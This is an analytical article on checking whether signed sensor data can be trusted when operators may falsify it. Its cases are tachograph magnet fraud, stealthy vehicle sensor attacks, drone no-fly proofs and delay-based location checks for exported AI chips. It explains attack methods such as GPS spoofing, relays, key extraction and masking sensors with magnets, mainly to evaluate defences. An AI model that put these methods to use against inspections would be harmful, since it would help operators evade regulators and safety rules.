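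Many systems merge their sensors' readings into one estimate, giving more weight to the more precise sensor, which can help an attacker. Suppose two sensors each have a standard deviation of 1 meter, and fog or rough ground increases the second sensor's to 3 meters. The usual weighting then gives the first sensor 90% of the influence, so a 4-meter error injected into its reading moves the estimate by 3.6 meters instead of 2. The alarm threshold also rises, to 9.5 meters, because the readings now differ more even without an attack. Xiao and colleagues cite an attack of this kind on software for self-driving cars, in which false GPS signals took control of the merged position when the LiDAR and motion sensors were uncertain.

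Sensors that work in different ways are harder to fool at the same time. A gyroscope's rate of turn should match the change in a magnetometer's compass heading, and Giechaskiel and Rasmussen cite a method that uses this relationship to detect false signals without new hardware. Identical sensors may share a weakness. For example, some gyroscopes contain a second, identical mass to cancel vibration, but ultrasound still affects them.

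Comparing two sensors misses small falsifications, but it is still useful because an outsider usually has to falsify both readings at the same time and by matching amounts. The warehouse operator can defeat the check by putting both thermometers in the same chilled box, where their readings will agree closely.

### Lies that fit a physical model

A device with only one sensor can compare each reading with a prediction, as the ship-tracking study and the yacht team's dead-reckoning check did. Researchers have known for years that false data can pass such checks. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) traces the idea to attacks on the software that estimates the state of a power grid.

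Checking a reading against a prediction can fail because the prediction usually starts from earlier readings, which may also be false. Suppose a robot's software accepts each reported position and uses it to predict the next one. If the false position drifts from the true one by 5 centimeters every second, each report is only 5 centimeters from its prediction, but after an hour the robot is 180 meters from its recorded position. *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) proves more generally that errors that look normal at every step can add up to an arbitrarily large total error.

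The proof depends on a quantity, such as a vehicle's position, that nothing pulls back towards a fixed value. Temperature is different because a warehouse with broken cooling has to warm up on a hot day. A model that includes the weather and the cooling system's electricity use can therefore limit how long false readings go undetected. A steady 4 °C in July with the compressor off would be suspicious even if every thermometer showed it. To hide the failure, the operator would have to falsify the electricity readings as well.

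*Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) describes a simulation in which an attacker altered the lane position reported to a small vehicle traveling at 20 kilometers per hour. The attacker had no model of the vehicle or details of its alarms, only recordings of normal driving, which showed how much the readings usually vary. By keeping the false data within that range, the attacker moved the vehicle 1.25 meters off course. A deviation of 0.9 meters was enough to leave the lane, and the vehicle stayed outside it for more than nine seconds.

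Seven monitors, each set to give false alarms 1% of the time, raised alarms for at most 2.4% of the readings during this attack. Cruder attacks, such as random values or replayed recordings, triggered alarms for 66% to 100% of readings. Tests against crude attacks are therefore weak evidence of how well a monitor would detect a careful one.

The attacker in this simulation changed numbers on the vehicle's internal network, which signing at the sensor would prevent. An outsider using sound or radio waves would need much finer control to achieve the same effect than most of the experiments in earlier sections achieved. An operator, who can record a sensor's normal behavior for months, resembles the simulated attacker much more closely.

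### Witnesses nearby

If the operator controls every sensor in the system, the verifier needs evidence from someone else's sensors. In *New Directions*, Wu, Pereira and colleagues (2017) proposed "proof-carrying sensing", in which nearby devices use the physical signals they share to confirm where and when a reading was made. The name comes from proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it is safe to run. The paper sets out a research agenda and includes only preliminary results.

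Some of the shared signals are already present in the environment, such as temperature, light, noise and the hum of mains electricity. The mains alternates about 50 times a second in Europe and 60 in North America, but the exact rate varies slightly as supply and demand change. These variations are nearly the same across a whole grid, and audio and video recordings pick them up. A verifier can date a recording by finding where its pattern of variations matches a reference log from the same grid.

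The hum is better evidence of time than of place. Hamburg and Rotterdam are on the same grid, so the hum would do little to show that the leased machine in the earlier example had moved. An operator could also remove the hum from an old recording and add the current one, which is available from any wall socket.

A device can also create a signal for its neighbors to detect. Wu and colleagues describe a radio network in which a sender hides random symbols in its transmissions to check whether a relay passes them on correctly. The correlation between the symbols sent and received is close to 1 for an honest relay and close to 0 for one that replaces them. In simulations, distinguishing the two took 50 to 100 symbols and less than half a second. A relay that corrupted only a quarter of the symbols would have a correlation of about 0.75 and be harder to identify.

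The vaccine owner could install a small heater in the warehouse and run it at random times. Thermometers in the room should respond within minutes, while one in a chilled box would respond late or not at all. This tests the air around the thermometer and not just the circuit, so it can detect the box, which few other checks can. The operator could put a second heater in the box, but would have to notice each burst of heat and reproduce its size and timing.

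Wu and colleagues argue that physical properties such as proximity are nearly impossible to fake remotely. This is a good argument against outsiders, but the operator is in the building and can move the witnesses or change what they measure. An attacker with an independent 10% chance of fooling each of three witnesses has a 0.1% chance of fooling all three, but the chance stays at 10% if all three are on a shelf that the operator can enclose. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on who owns the witnesses, who chose their positions, and whether one action can affect them all. A thermometer that belongs to another tenant and runs on a separate power supply is better evidence than five of the operator's own. Signal delays can provide similar evidence about distance, as a later section explains.

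### Shields, filters and sealed cases

Shielding and filtering are meant to keep false signals out rather than detect them. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen report that in the *Ghost Talk* experiments, a metal shield with large gaps weakened the injected signal by 40 decibels. A filter on a Bluetooth headset gave the same reduction and still let ordinary sound through.

Reducing the interference by 40 decibels leaves a ten-thousandth of its power, or a hundredth of its voltage. The offset from a nonlinear amplifier is proportional to the square of the interfering voltage, so the thermometer's 80-millivolt offset would fall to 0.008 millivolts, equivalent to less than a thousandth of a degree. To restore the original offset, an outsider would have to raise the transmitter's power from 3 watts to 30,000 watts or move it about a hundred times closer, for example from 6 meters to 6 centimeters. An operator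 could easily get that close, but an outsider usually could not.

The filter has to come before the amplifier, as the thermometer example showed. In one experiment that Giechaskiel and Rasmussen cite, a 10-hertz filter did not remove false gyroscope readings even though the sound that caused them vibrated thousands of times a second. Shielding has drawbacks too. Foam protected hard drives from sound, except at lower frequencies, but made them 10 °C hotter, which can also cause a drive to fail. Every opening for a wire weakens a metal shield, and a sensor has to stay exposed to whatever it measures.

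Tamper-evident cases help guard against tampering by the operator. A seal shows an inspector that someone has opened the case, and a switch inside can record the opening in the signed data. This makes it harder to attach probes or replace the transducer unnoticed. But the operator can still change a temperature reading by chilling the whole unit without opening the case.

A better arrangement is to seal the sensor in with the thing it measures. Shin and colleagues' work led to a similar suggestion for active sensors, to enclose the emitter, the receiver and the measured object together. The vaccine owner could put the thermometer among the vials and seal the carton before it reaches the warehouse. The operator could still refrigerate the carton, but that would keep the vaccines cold, as the owner wants. This works for cartons but would be difficult for the air in a city or the position of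 a ship.

### What to sign besides the value

If a device signs the evidence underlying its checks, the verifier can set its own thresholds and apply tests invented later. It could do neither if the device ran all the checks itself and signed only "4.0 °C, checks passed".

| Signed with the value | What the verifier can test | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Raw samples | Clipping, unusual noise, and noise copied from an earlier recording | Large files that may reveal private information |
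| Challenges and responses | Whether the output changed when the device switched the sensor off | The pattern must stay secret until the test is over |
| Health checks, such as amplifier saturation, supply voltage and case openings | Whether the sensor was working within its normal limits | A short summary can miss a brief or unfamiliar attack |
| Readings from neighboring sensors | Agreement, delays and missing witnesses | Exposes other people's data |

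The signature should cover the time of each sample and the sensor's settings as well as the reading. Neighboring sensors should sign with their own keys and, if possible, send their readings straight to the verifier. Otherwise the operator could leave out readings that disagree. If the verifier chooses the challenges, it has to encrypt them before sending them to the device, or the operator can read them in advance.

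Most of this evidence takes up little space. If the warehouse thermometer sends one reading a minute, with 16 bytes of data and a 64-byte signature, it produces about 115 kilobytes a day. A 20-bit switching test adds 40 samples of two bytes each to each reading, which doubles the total. But raw samples at 1,000 a second take up 173 megabytes a day, roughly 1,500 times as much as the signed readings alone.

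Instead of sending all the raw samples, the device can store them locally and include a 32-byte cryptographic fingerprint of each minute's samples in the signed reading. The verifier later asks for a few randomly chosen minutes and checks that the samples match their fingerprints. Sending ten minutes of samples a day would add only 1.2 megabytes. Once the device has sent a fingerprint, the operator can't replace the samples behind it, but can still delete them and blame a disk failure. The contract therefore has to treat missing samples as a failed check, at least when samples go missing repeatedly.

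Raw samples might give some evidence of whether a sensor is in a large room or a chilled box. A large room warms slightly when someone opens the loading door, while a domestic refrigerator has a regular cooling cycle. An operator who knew the verifier looked for these patterns could try to imitate them, but would have to do so before the device signed the samples, without knowing which minutes the verifier would request.

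Privacy is harder to protect. Xiao and colleagues note that motion sensors can pick up enough vibration from nearby speech to reconstruct private conversations, so raw samples from a truck's accelerometer might reveal what the driver said. Mains hum in a recording can show when it was made and on which grid. Storing samples locally and releasing only a few minutes limits the exposure, but even one minute can contain a private conversation. Attested code on the device could instead run the verifier's tests and release only the results. The verifier could then apply new tests to old data only if the device kept the samples and could run those tests later.

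## Signed records from vehicles and drones whose operators may cheat

European trucks have used several of these checks for years. The European Union normally limits truck and bus drivers to nine hours of driving a day, with a 45-minute break after four and a half hours. Since May 2006, newly registered vehicles have needed a digital tachograph, which records when the vehicle moves and signs the data. The company owns the equipment, and both the company and the driver can gain from a false record. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011) put staff costs at 30% to 40% of operating costs in road transport, so a firm whose drivers ignore the limits can undercut its competitors.

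### From the gearbox to a signed file

A motion sensor in the gearbox produces an electrical pulse each time a tooth of a turning gear passes. A cable carries the pulses to the vehicle unit in the cab, which works out the speed:

speed = pulses per hour / *k*

Here *k* is the number of pulses per kilometer, which a workshop measures for each vehicle. If *k* is 8,000, a truck at 80 kilometers per hour produces about 178 pulses a second. When the pulses stop, the unit records that the vehicle has stopped, and the driver can select "rest". The unit stores these activities in its own memory and on the driver's smart card.

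The cable is an obvious place to interfere, so the sensor sends its measurement in both analog and digital form, as described in Applus+ Laboratories' *LESIKAR, a.s. trusted Applus+ to conduct the Common Criteria EAL 4+ security*. The digital messages are encrypted and include the sensor's count of its pulses. If someone adds or removes pulses on the cable, the unit's count no longer matches the sensor's, and the unit records an error. The unit also signs the files that inspectors download.

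### How a magnet turns driving into rest

Many motion sensors detect the gear's teeth by the small changes the teeth cause in a magnetic field. A strong magnet masks these changes, and the sensor stops producing pulses even though the gear is turning. The encrypted count stops too, so it still matches the count from the cable. The unit then records a moving truck as resting and signs the record.

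The EU's security requirements for motion sensors had listed electromagnetic attacks among the threats, along with unscrewing the sensor from the gearbox, so an industry representative was not quite right to tell Commercial Motor in 2010 that "nobody predicted" how easily a magnet could disrupt the sensor. But the early designs protected the cable much better than the transducer. By 2011, devices made for this fraud were on sale, and television programs in the Netherlands, Italy and France had explained it.

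Estimates of how common the fraud was are rough. The European Commission's 2011 assessment counted about 300,000 recording-equipment offences in nine million roadside checks in 2007 and 2008, or about 3%. Police and inspection bodies informally attributed about 30% of tachograph offences to magnets and similar devices, and about 40% to misuse of driver cards, such as driving with someone else's. These figures suggest inspectors found a magnet or similar device in about one check in a hundred. The share of all trucks with such a device could be lower, because inspectors pick out suspicious trucks, or higher, because the devices are hard to find.

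The assessment's figure for the whole fleet is less useful. It assumes that 2% of vehicles broke the tachograph rules and puts that at 45,000, but 2% of the roughly six million vehicles with tachographs is 120,000.

Inspectors can recognize the fraud from a record in which a truck slows from 80 kilometers per hour to zero almost instantly, which suggests that the sensor lost its signal. Broken seals are another sign, although the quality of seals varied between countries and fakes were available online. The sensor is hard to reach at the roadside, so inspectors often need a workshop to examine it. Workshops also fit the seals, and an estimated 30% of the workshops that had serviced the older paper tachographs had been involved in fraud. Authorities tried to exclude these workshops when approving others for digital tachographs, but inspectors still distrusted some of the approved ones.

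Penalties for tachograph fraud were sometimes far below the maximum. Commercial Motor reported that British magistrates fined one driver £200 for using a magnet, when the maximum was £5,000 and two years in prison.

### A second source of motion data

*Commission Regulation (EU) No 1266/2009* required two countermeasures from October 2012. Motion sensors had to be immune to magnetic fields or react to them in a way that made the vehicle unit record a fault. The unit also had to compare the sensor's data with at least one independent source of motion data, such as satellite positioning or another moving part of the vehicle. If the sensor showed zero speed while the other source showed movement for more than a minute, the unit had to record a "vehicle motion conflict".

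The regulation let companies keep tachographs they had already installed, so many trucks remained vulnerable. The unit also stored motion conflicts only in its own memory, so an inspector who read only the driver's card would miss them. If the second source was a wheel-speed sensor, the operator still had physical access to it. According to the 2011 assessment, the changes would make manipulation harder but not impossible.

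Manufacturers also need a security certificate for a motion sensor before regulators approve it. The Joint Research Centre, the EU's in-house research service, sponsored the requirements for this certificate.

### Comparing the gearbox with satellites

The smart tachograph, which new vehicles have needed since June 2019, adds a satellite navigation receiver. Researchers at the Joint Research Centre tested its speed check in Inside GNSS's *Speed Verification in the Smart Tachograph*. The check measures the difference between the satellite speed and the vehicle's own speed every 10 seconds. It takes the 30 differences from the last five minutes, discards the six largest, and averages the other 24:

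*T* = (sum of the 24 smallest differences) / 24

The unit records a motion conflict if *T* exceeds 10 kilometers per hour. Suppose a magnet stops the sensor on a truck traveling at 80 kilometers per hour, so each new difference is 80. After 90 seconds, nine of the 30 differences are wrong. The check discards six of them, and the other three give *T* = 3 × 80/24 = 10, exactly the limit. A tenth wrong difference raises *T* to 13.3, so the unit records a conflict after about 100 seconds. Discarding the largest differences prevents a short tunnel from causing a false alarm.

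The team used three cars because a truck would have been too expensive and complicated. In eight hours of driving on the research campus and repeated trips on a 130-kilometer highway route, the check never raised a false alarm. *T* stayed below 1.5 kilometers per hour with the main receiver and below 2 with a cheap smartphone.

The researchers also altered the recorded data to imitate fraud. Delaying one set of speeds by more than about five seconds triggered the alarm. Reducing one set by 20% at an average speed of 50 kilometers per hour did not, because the two sets then differed by only 10 kilometers per hour. An operator could use that margin to hide some speeding but very little driving time, since a truck has to appear stationary for its driver to appear to be resting.

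The team concluded that an attacker would have to falsify both sources at once, which would be quite difficult. This is convincing for a moving truck, because the two false speeds would have to change together. A resting truck is easier to imitate because both speeds only have to be zero. The team did not test such an attack on a real vehicle. The newest tachographs also authenticate Galileo's messages, but signals relayed from an antenna at the company's depot would still pass authentication.

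The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014) added a check that is harder for the operator to influence. Roadside officers can use short-range radio to read some of a passing truck's tachograph data, including recent motion conflicts and the speed being recorded. If an officer sees a truck pass at 80 kilometers per hour while its tachograph records zero, that is strong evidence of a fault or fraud, even if the operator has falsified every source on board.

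### What the inspection figures can show

According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024), recording-equipment offences made up 12% of about 3.03 million offences in 2021 and 2022, up from 9% of 2.25 million in the previous two years. Their number therefore rose from about 200,000 to 360,000. Fraud may not have increased by the same amount, because the category includes misuse and malfunctions as well as manipulation, and inspectors visited 44% more companies.

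The figures are also weak evidence about the smart tachograph, because only 2% of vehicles checked at the roadside had one, according to an accompanying European Commission staff document. A motion conflict recorded in a truck's memory deters cheating only if inspectors read it, but the number of officers trained to analyze digital records fell from 20,058 to 17,081, and the number of devices they had for doing so fell by more than a third.

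Tachograph fraud continues. Transport Online's *Poolse vrachtwagenchauffeur betrapt op manipulatie tachograaf* (2026) reported that Austrian police stopped a driver on November 3 on suspicion of tachograph manipulation and found 34 offences. Later that month, Spanish police arrested two drivers after an inspection found signs of tampering, according to The Leader's *Two drivers arrested over tampered tachograph on AP-7 near Cartagena* (2026). The European Labour Authority notes that the rules have covered vans over 2.5 tonnes on international journeys since July 2026, which increases the number of vehicles to check.

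The United States uses electronic logging devices for the same purpose. *CVSA study links ELD tampering to nearly 56% higher crash rate* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports on the crash records of companies that inspectors had cited for tampering with these devices. The link doesn't prove that tampering caused the extra crashes, because a company that falsifies hours may also neglect its brakes.

### A drone's signed alibi

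Drone operators could face a similar check on where they fly. Liu, Hojjati and colleagues, in *AliDrone* (2018), designed a system in which an operator proves that a drone stayed out of no-fly zones:

1. The operator registers the drone with an auditor, such as an aviation authority. Protected hardware on the drone holds a secret key that the operator can't read, and the auditor receives the matching public key.
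2. Landowners register circular no-fly zones, and the operator requests a list of them before each flight.
3. During the flight, isolated code on the drone reads the GPS receiver and signs each position with its time.
4. After the flight, the operator sends the signed positions to the auditor. If a landowner reports the drone, the operator has to prove that it could not have entered the zone.

The proof depends on the drone's maximum speed. Suppose the drone is *D*₁ meters from the edge of a zone at time *t*₁ and *D*₂ meters away at time *t*₂. To enter the zone in between, it would have to travel at least *D*₁ + *D*₂. It therefore stayed out if

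*D*₁ + *D*₂ > *v*ₘₐₓ(*t*₂ − *t*₁)

The team set *v*ₘₐₓ to the American legal limit of 100 miles per hour, or about 45 meters per second. A drone 100 meters from a zone needs a signed position at least every 4.5 seconds, while one 10 meters away needs one every 0.45 seconds. To save work, the device signs only when the inequality is close to failing. However, a drone that exceeds the legal limit could enter a zone between two samples and still have a valid proof.

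The team tested the system by driving a car with a GPS receiver and then replaying the recorded positions to the signing software. On a 12-minute drive away from an airport, the adaptive method needed 14 signed positions, compared with 649 when sampling about once a second. The team then drove about a mile past 94 houses, each with its own small zone. Sampling twice a second left 39 gaps in the proof, while the adaptive method left one, when the GPS receiver missed an update about 8 meters from a zone.

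On the residential route, signing with a 1,024-bit key used about 1.6% of a small computer's processing capacity and 0.3% of its memory, but keys of that length are too short by current standards. With a 2,048-bit key, the computer could not keep up with the receiver's maximum rate of five positions a second. Newer signature methods are much faster, so computing load is probably not the main obstacle.

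The GPS signal is the harder problem. The team excluded spoofing from its threat model, arguing that existing defenses can deal with it, but later acknowledged that this is harder when the attacker owns the drone. It suggested adding a spoofing detector to the protected hardware so that suspicious positions would not be signed. The prototype's receiver was also a separate part, which an operator could replace with a device that sends false coordinates, so the team recommended building the receiver into the hardware.

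That would not stop the operator from leaving the signing computer in a car parked outside the zone and flying the drone without it, which is the drone equivalent of the chilled box. The landowner's sighting is the only evidence in the system that the operator doesn't control, yet the auditor would dismiss it because the signed positions would place the drone elsewhere. Photographs from the landowner could help if the auditor were willing to weigh them against a valid signature.

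### Remote identification of drones

American and European rules now require many drones to broadcast their identity and position in flight, so that people on the ground can find out whose they are. Lei Fu and colleagues, in *Is Alice Really in Wonderland?* (2024), point out that these systems check the drone's identity but not the position it reports. A drone that receives a false GPS signal therefore broadcasts a false position, much as a ship does over AIS.

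AliDrone gives an auditor a protected record of the whole flight, but only afterwards. Remote identification data is less well protected, but nearby observers receive it while they can still look for the drone. A police officer who receives a broadcast knows that a transmitter is within radio range, so something is wrong if the broadcast gives a position 50 kilometers away. Several receivers in different places could also estimate where the signal came from, but a single officer with a phone could not.

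Fu and colleagues propose checking the position with ultra-wideband radio, which can measure distance by timing short pulses, and storing the results on a blockchain run by public authorities. Most of the protection against false positions would come from the radio measurements, because a blockchain only makes records hard to change once they are stored, including false ones.

### Recorders in automated vehicles

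After a crash involving an automated vehicle, investigators first need to know whether a person or the software was driving. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping in cars, requires a recorder for this purpose. The recorder logs when the system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, began an emergency maneuver or detected a collision. Manufacturers have to protect these records against manipulation, but the rule doesn't require them to keep camera or LiDAR recordings. A separate event data recorder, which many ordinary cars also have, stores measurements such as speed and braking from the seconds around a crash. A 2024 American rule lengthens the recorded period before the crash from five seconds to 20.

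Signatures are well suited to showing whether the driver or the automated system was driving. Whether the system was on is a fact about the software, so recording it doesn't require a sensor. If attested code signs each change as it happens, the investigator has good evidence of it. Evidence about speed or the driver's attention is weaker because it depends on sensors.

A crash also leaves evidence outside the vehicle, such as skid marks, damage and recordings from other cars. The 2009 tachograph regulation notes that investigators may use the unit's detailed speed file after an accident. If a magnet had stopped the sensor, that file would show the truck as stationary when it crashed, contradicting the outside evidence.

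A routine compliance check has no such evidence. Suppose a city allows a company's driverless taxis to operate only on certain streets and below 50 kilometers per hour. The company's signed logs depend on sensors that the company installed, and often on software and keys that it controls. The city could check the logs for a sample of trips against its own traffic cameras, which would independently measure time, place and speed.

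The company may also leave out part of a true record. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to the US road safety regulator omitted the dragging, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Signing the vehicle's data would not have prevented this. Numbering the signed files in sequence would let a regulator notice a missing file, but only if it asked for the whole sequence.

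### Checks outside the operator's control

| System | Comparison with another source | Operator's control over that source |
|---|---|---|
| Original digital tachograph | The motion sensor's encrypted pulse count | A magnet stops both counts |
| Tachograph under the 2012 rules | A second source of motion data | The equipment is on the operator's truck |
| Smart tachograph | Satellite speed, and an officer's view during a remote reading | The operator can reach the antenna but can't control the officer |
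| AliDrone | None for the GPS position | The landowner is independent, but signed positions outweigh a sighting |
| Remote identification | None required, though nearby receivers could help | The operator doesn't control other people's receivers |
| Automated vehicle recorder | None required, though a crash leaves other evidence | Usually little control after a crash, but more in routine checks |

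Infrequent independent checks can deter repeated fraud. If each falsified truck journey has a 1% chance of being checked by an officer who compares the truck with its tachograph, the chance of getting caught at least once in 200 journeys is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. A driver who cheats every working day would probably be caught within a year, though a £200 fine might be too small to deter them. The same 1% chance would hardly deter a drone operator who needs to cross a no-fly zone only once.

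## Proving where an AI chip is by signal delay

Inspectors seldom enter the foreign data centers that house exported AI chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, mainly to keep them out of China. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) point out in *5G CATS* that these controls govern sales and do not verify where a chip ends up. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cited an estimate that smugglers took 100,000 controlled chips into China in 2024, though the true number could be from tens of thousands to a million. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. But on December 3, 2026, he told a Senate committee that he believed smuggling was happening, as Mollman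 (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

Inspections can fail too. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that after sending servers to China, the group set out non-working replicas with copied labels and serial-number stickers for inspectors to find. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit. A replica with the right sticker still can't sign a message with the key inside the missing chip.

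### Why not GPS

A signed GPS position would not reliably prove where a chip is. Satellite signals often can't get through a data center's walls, and the chip's owner controls the building. The owner could feed the receiver counterfeit signals, as the Texas team did on the yacht, or relay genuine ones from an approved site.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compared GPS with methods based on nearby radio transmitters and on signal delay. GPS is usually accurate to between 3 and 100 meters, while signal delay locates a chip only to within 10 to 1,000 kilometers. IAPS still preferred signal delay because it is much harder to falsify and because export control mostly requires knowing which country a chip is in.

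### A distance limit from a round trip

Delay-based verification uses landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places. One check has three steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature.

If the round trip takes *t* and the chip spends *p* of that time computing its reply, the distance *d* between them satisfies

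*d* ≤ *v*(*t* − *p*)/2

where *v* is the fastest speed at which the signal could have traveled. Light covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if *t* − *p* is 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Light in ordinary optical fiber travels at about two thirds of that speed, which gives about 1,000 kilometers. The larger figure is safer, because a microwave link through the air is nearly as fast as light in a vacuum and the landmark can't tell which route a reply took.

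Suppose a company has permission to use a chip in Singapore, which is about 2,000 kilometers from the nearest part of Hainan, China's southernmost province. A signal from Singapore would take at least 13 milliseconds to reach Hainan and return, or 20 through fiber. If the chip answers a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it isn't in Hainan or anywhere on the Chinese mainland. Ruling out China is harder for a data center in Hanoi, which is less than 150 kilometers from the border, because the reply would have to arrive in under a millisecond.

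### Why delay is harder to fake than GPS

An operator can delay a reply or send it by a longer route, but this only makes the chip look farther away. The operator cannot make a signal travel faster than light. A GPS spoofer has no such limit, because the receiver works out its position from arrival times, which the spoofer can make earlier or later.

The relay that worked against signed satellite signals fails here. In the earlier example, an operator moved a leased machine from Hamburg to Rotterdam and hid the relay's delay in the receiver's clock error. A landmark in Hamburg times the machine's reply with its own clock, which the operator can't adjust. Since the machine is 400 kilometers away, the round trip takes at least 2.7 milliseconds, and a limit of 2 milliseconds would expose the move.

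The method can show that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is far away. If a chip in Shenzhen waited 30 milliseconds before answering a landmark in nearby Hong Kong, its reply would be consistent with a location thousands of kilometers away. Landmarks therefore belong near approved sites, where a quick reply is evidence that the chip is in the right place. A slow reply might only mean that the network was busy, so the landmark can repeat the test and use the fastest result. AI Frontiers notes that if a chip always replies slowly, its possible locations could span the globe, which would look suspicious.

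A verifier loses some of this protection if it calculates distances from typical internet speeds, which are slower than a direct fiber because traffic takes indirect routes and waits at routers. If the verifier assumes 60 kilometers of distance per millisecond of round-trip time, it would conclude that a chip replying in 20 milliseconds is at most 1,200 kilometers away, but with a direct fiber the chip could be 2,000 kilometers away. IAPS warns that an adversary could make a chip seem closer in this way by using dark fiber, which is spare cable that a company can use without sharing it.

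### What the limit assumes

The signature shows that the key is near the landmark, which proves the chip is there only if the chip still holds the only copy of the key. An operator who extracted the key could put it in a cheap computer in Singapore and send the chip to China. Nvidia stores the key on the chip, where it is small and hard to reach. But Tee and Happel note in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) that Nvidia did not design this protection to withstand advanced physical attacks, and that laboratory tools such as focused ion beams might extract the key.

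Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler would have to repeat the extraction for every chip. If each extraction took about six months, as the TPM attack mentioned in the first section did, extracting the keys for a cluster of thousands would make no sense, although later extractions from the same model would probably be quicker. A government that wanted only a few chips might accept the time and effort.

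The landmark also has to be where the verifier thinks it is. Transformer describes a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips that used servers from Google's cloud instead of dedicated ones. This is cheaper, but the verifier has to trust Google about where its servers are. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that an adversary who takes over a landmark can report false travel times.

The verifier subtracts an allowance for processing time, *p*, from the measured delay. If it allows 5 milliseconds for a signature that the operator can produce in one, the spare 4 milliseconds could hide 600 kilometers at the speed of light. A cautious verifier can set *p* to zero, which removes the operator's advantage. This loosens the distance limit, but only slightly when a signature takes a fraction of a millisecond.

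Finally, a chip can answer only when it is installed and connected. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that the method reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, where much of the smuggling happens. A smuggled chip might never answer, and its owner could say it had broken. That excuse is plausible for one chip but not for many, because a study they cite found that a supercomputing center physically replaced only about 0.45% of its chips a year. At that rate, a company with 10,000 chips would lose about 45 a year, so it would need to explain why 2,000 weren't answering.

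The verifier could then ask to see some of the missing chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest choosing serial numbers at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. This would also hinder an operator who had extracted the keys, because a computer in Singapore could use them to answer the verifier, but the operator would still have to produce the original chips.

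### Identifying a chip by its manufacturing differences

Tee and Happel tried to remove the dependence on a stored key. Graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of AI chip, contain many small processors, and no two GPUs are manufactured exactly alike. Their program makes a GPU's processors race to add one to a shared counter. Small differences in the hardware affect the order in which they do this, so the order serves as a fingerprint.

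An operator could record a fixed fingerprint once and send it from anywhere, so the program starts from a number called a seed, which changes the race and therefore the fingerprint. The maker would record each GPU's fingerprints for many secret seeds before selling it. A landmark would later send one of these seeds, compare the reply with the recorded fingerprint, and never use that seed again.

The researchers tested 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs, running each one ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in total. For each GPU and seed, they registered eight runs and tried to identify the GPU from the other two. A single run matched the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When they used the better match of the two runs, they identified the right GPU every time, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%. A separate test of eight GPUs with 16 seeds confirmed that different seeds produce clearly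 different fingerprints.

These are good results for a small trial, but timing is a serious problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds. If the verifier set *p* to zero, as it safely can with a signature, the distance limit would be 435,000 kilometers, which is farther than the Moon. Subtracting the expected 2.9 seconds doesn't solve this, because an operator who made the program run 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide 2,900 kilometers of fiber. Tee and Happel recognize the danger and mention overclocking (running a chip above its normal speed).

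Separating the two tests would not help much either. A computer in Singapore with an extracted key could answer the quick distance test and forward the slow fingerprint test to the real GPU in China.

Registration would also take time. One check a day for five years requires about 1,800 seeds. At eight runs per seed, as in the trial, the maker would have to run every GPU for nearly 12 hours before selling it. The team has not yet established whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts and temperature changes, or whether an adversary could simulate a GPU well enough to answer in its place.

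### Putting a radio beside the chip

Rajaraman and colleagues address the timing problem with new hardware. A normal reply passes through the host computer's software, its network card and the internet, each of which adds an unpredictable delay. The landmark has to allow for these delays to avoid rejecting correctly located chips, and an operator can use that allowance to hide a relay. Every kilometer of fiber adds about 10 microseconds to the round trip, so each millisecond of allowance can hide about 100 kilometers of distance.

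In the 5G proposal, the chip's package contains a radio that communicates with a private mobile-phone cell at the approved site. A licensed carrier, rather than the chip's owner, runs the cell. The chip includes the cell's identity in each reply, and the verifier checks that identity against the carrier's records.

The team simulated this with ordinary 5G and with a low-latency version meant for uses such as remote surgery. Ordinary 5G performed badly because a device has to wait its turn to transmit, and that wait can hide the delay added by a long relay.

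| Result in simulation | Ordinary 5G | Low-latency 5G |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest honest reply | 17.11 ms | 3.11 ms |
| Slowest reply the landmark accepts | 56.40 ms | 5.72 ms |
| Estimated length of relay that fits in the gap | 3,928 km | 260 km |
| Relay length at which the landmark rejects every reply | 2,000 km | 300 km |

The landmark sets its delay limit so that it rejects one honest reply in a thousand. Rajaraman and colleagues built on an earlier design that sent its signals through power lines and permanently erased a chip's key after a failed check. In the simulation, this rule would have disabled 11 of 20 honest chips within 1,000 checks. The team instead gives each chip short-lived permission to run, which the chip renews each time it passes, and flags a chip as suspect if it fails nine or more of its last 1,000 checks. This rule caught all 20 chips behind a 100-kilometer relay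 and 14 of 20 behind a 50-kilometer one, without flagging any honest chips.

Nobody has built the system, and the simulated cell served one chip with no other traffic. The simulator also lacked two features that should make real low-latency 5G faster, so the results could be wrong in either direction. The team leaves open the harder question of how to measure a site's normal delay without the owner interfering. An owner who added 5 milliseconds to every reply during that measurement could later remove the delay and hide about 500 kilometers of fiber.

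### The Chip Security Act

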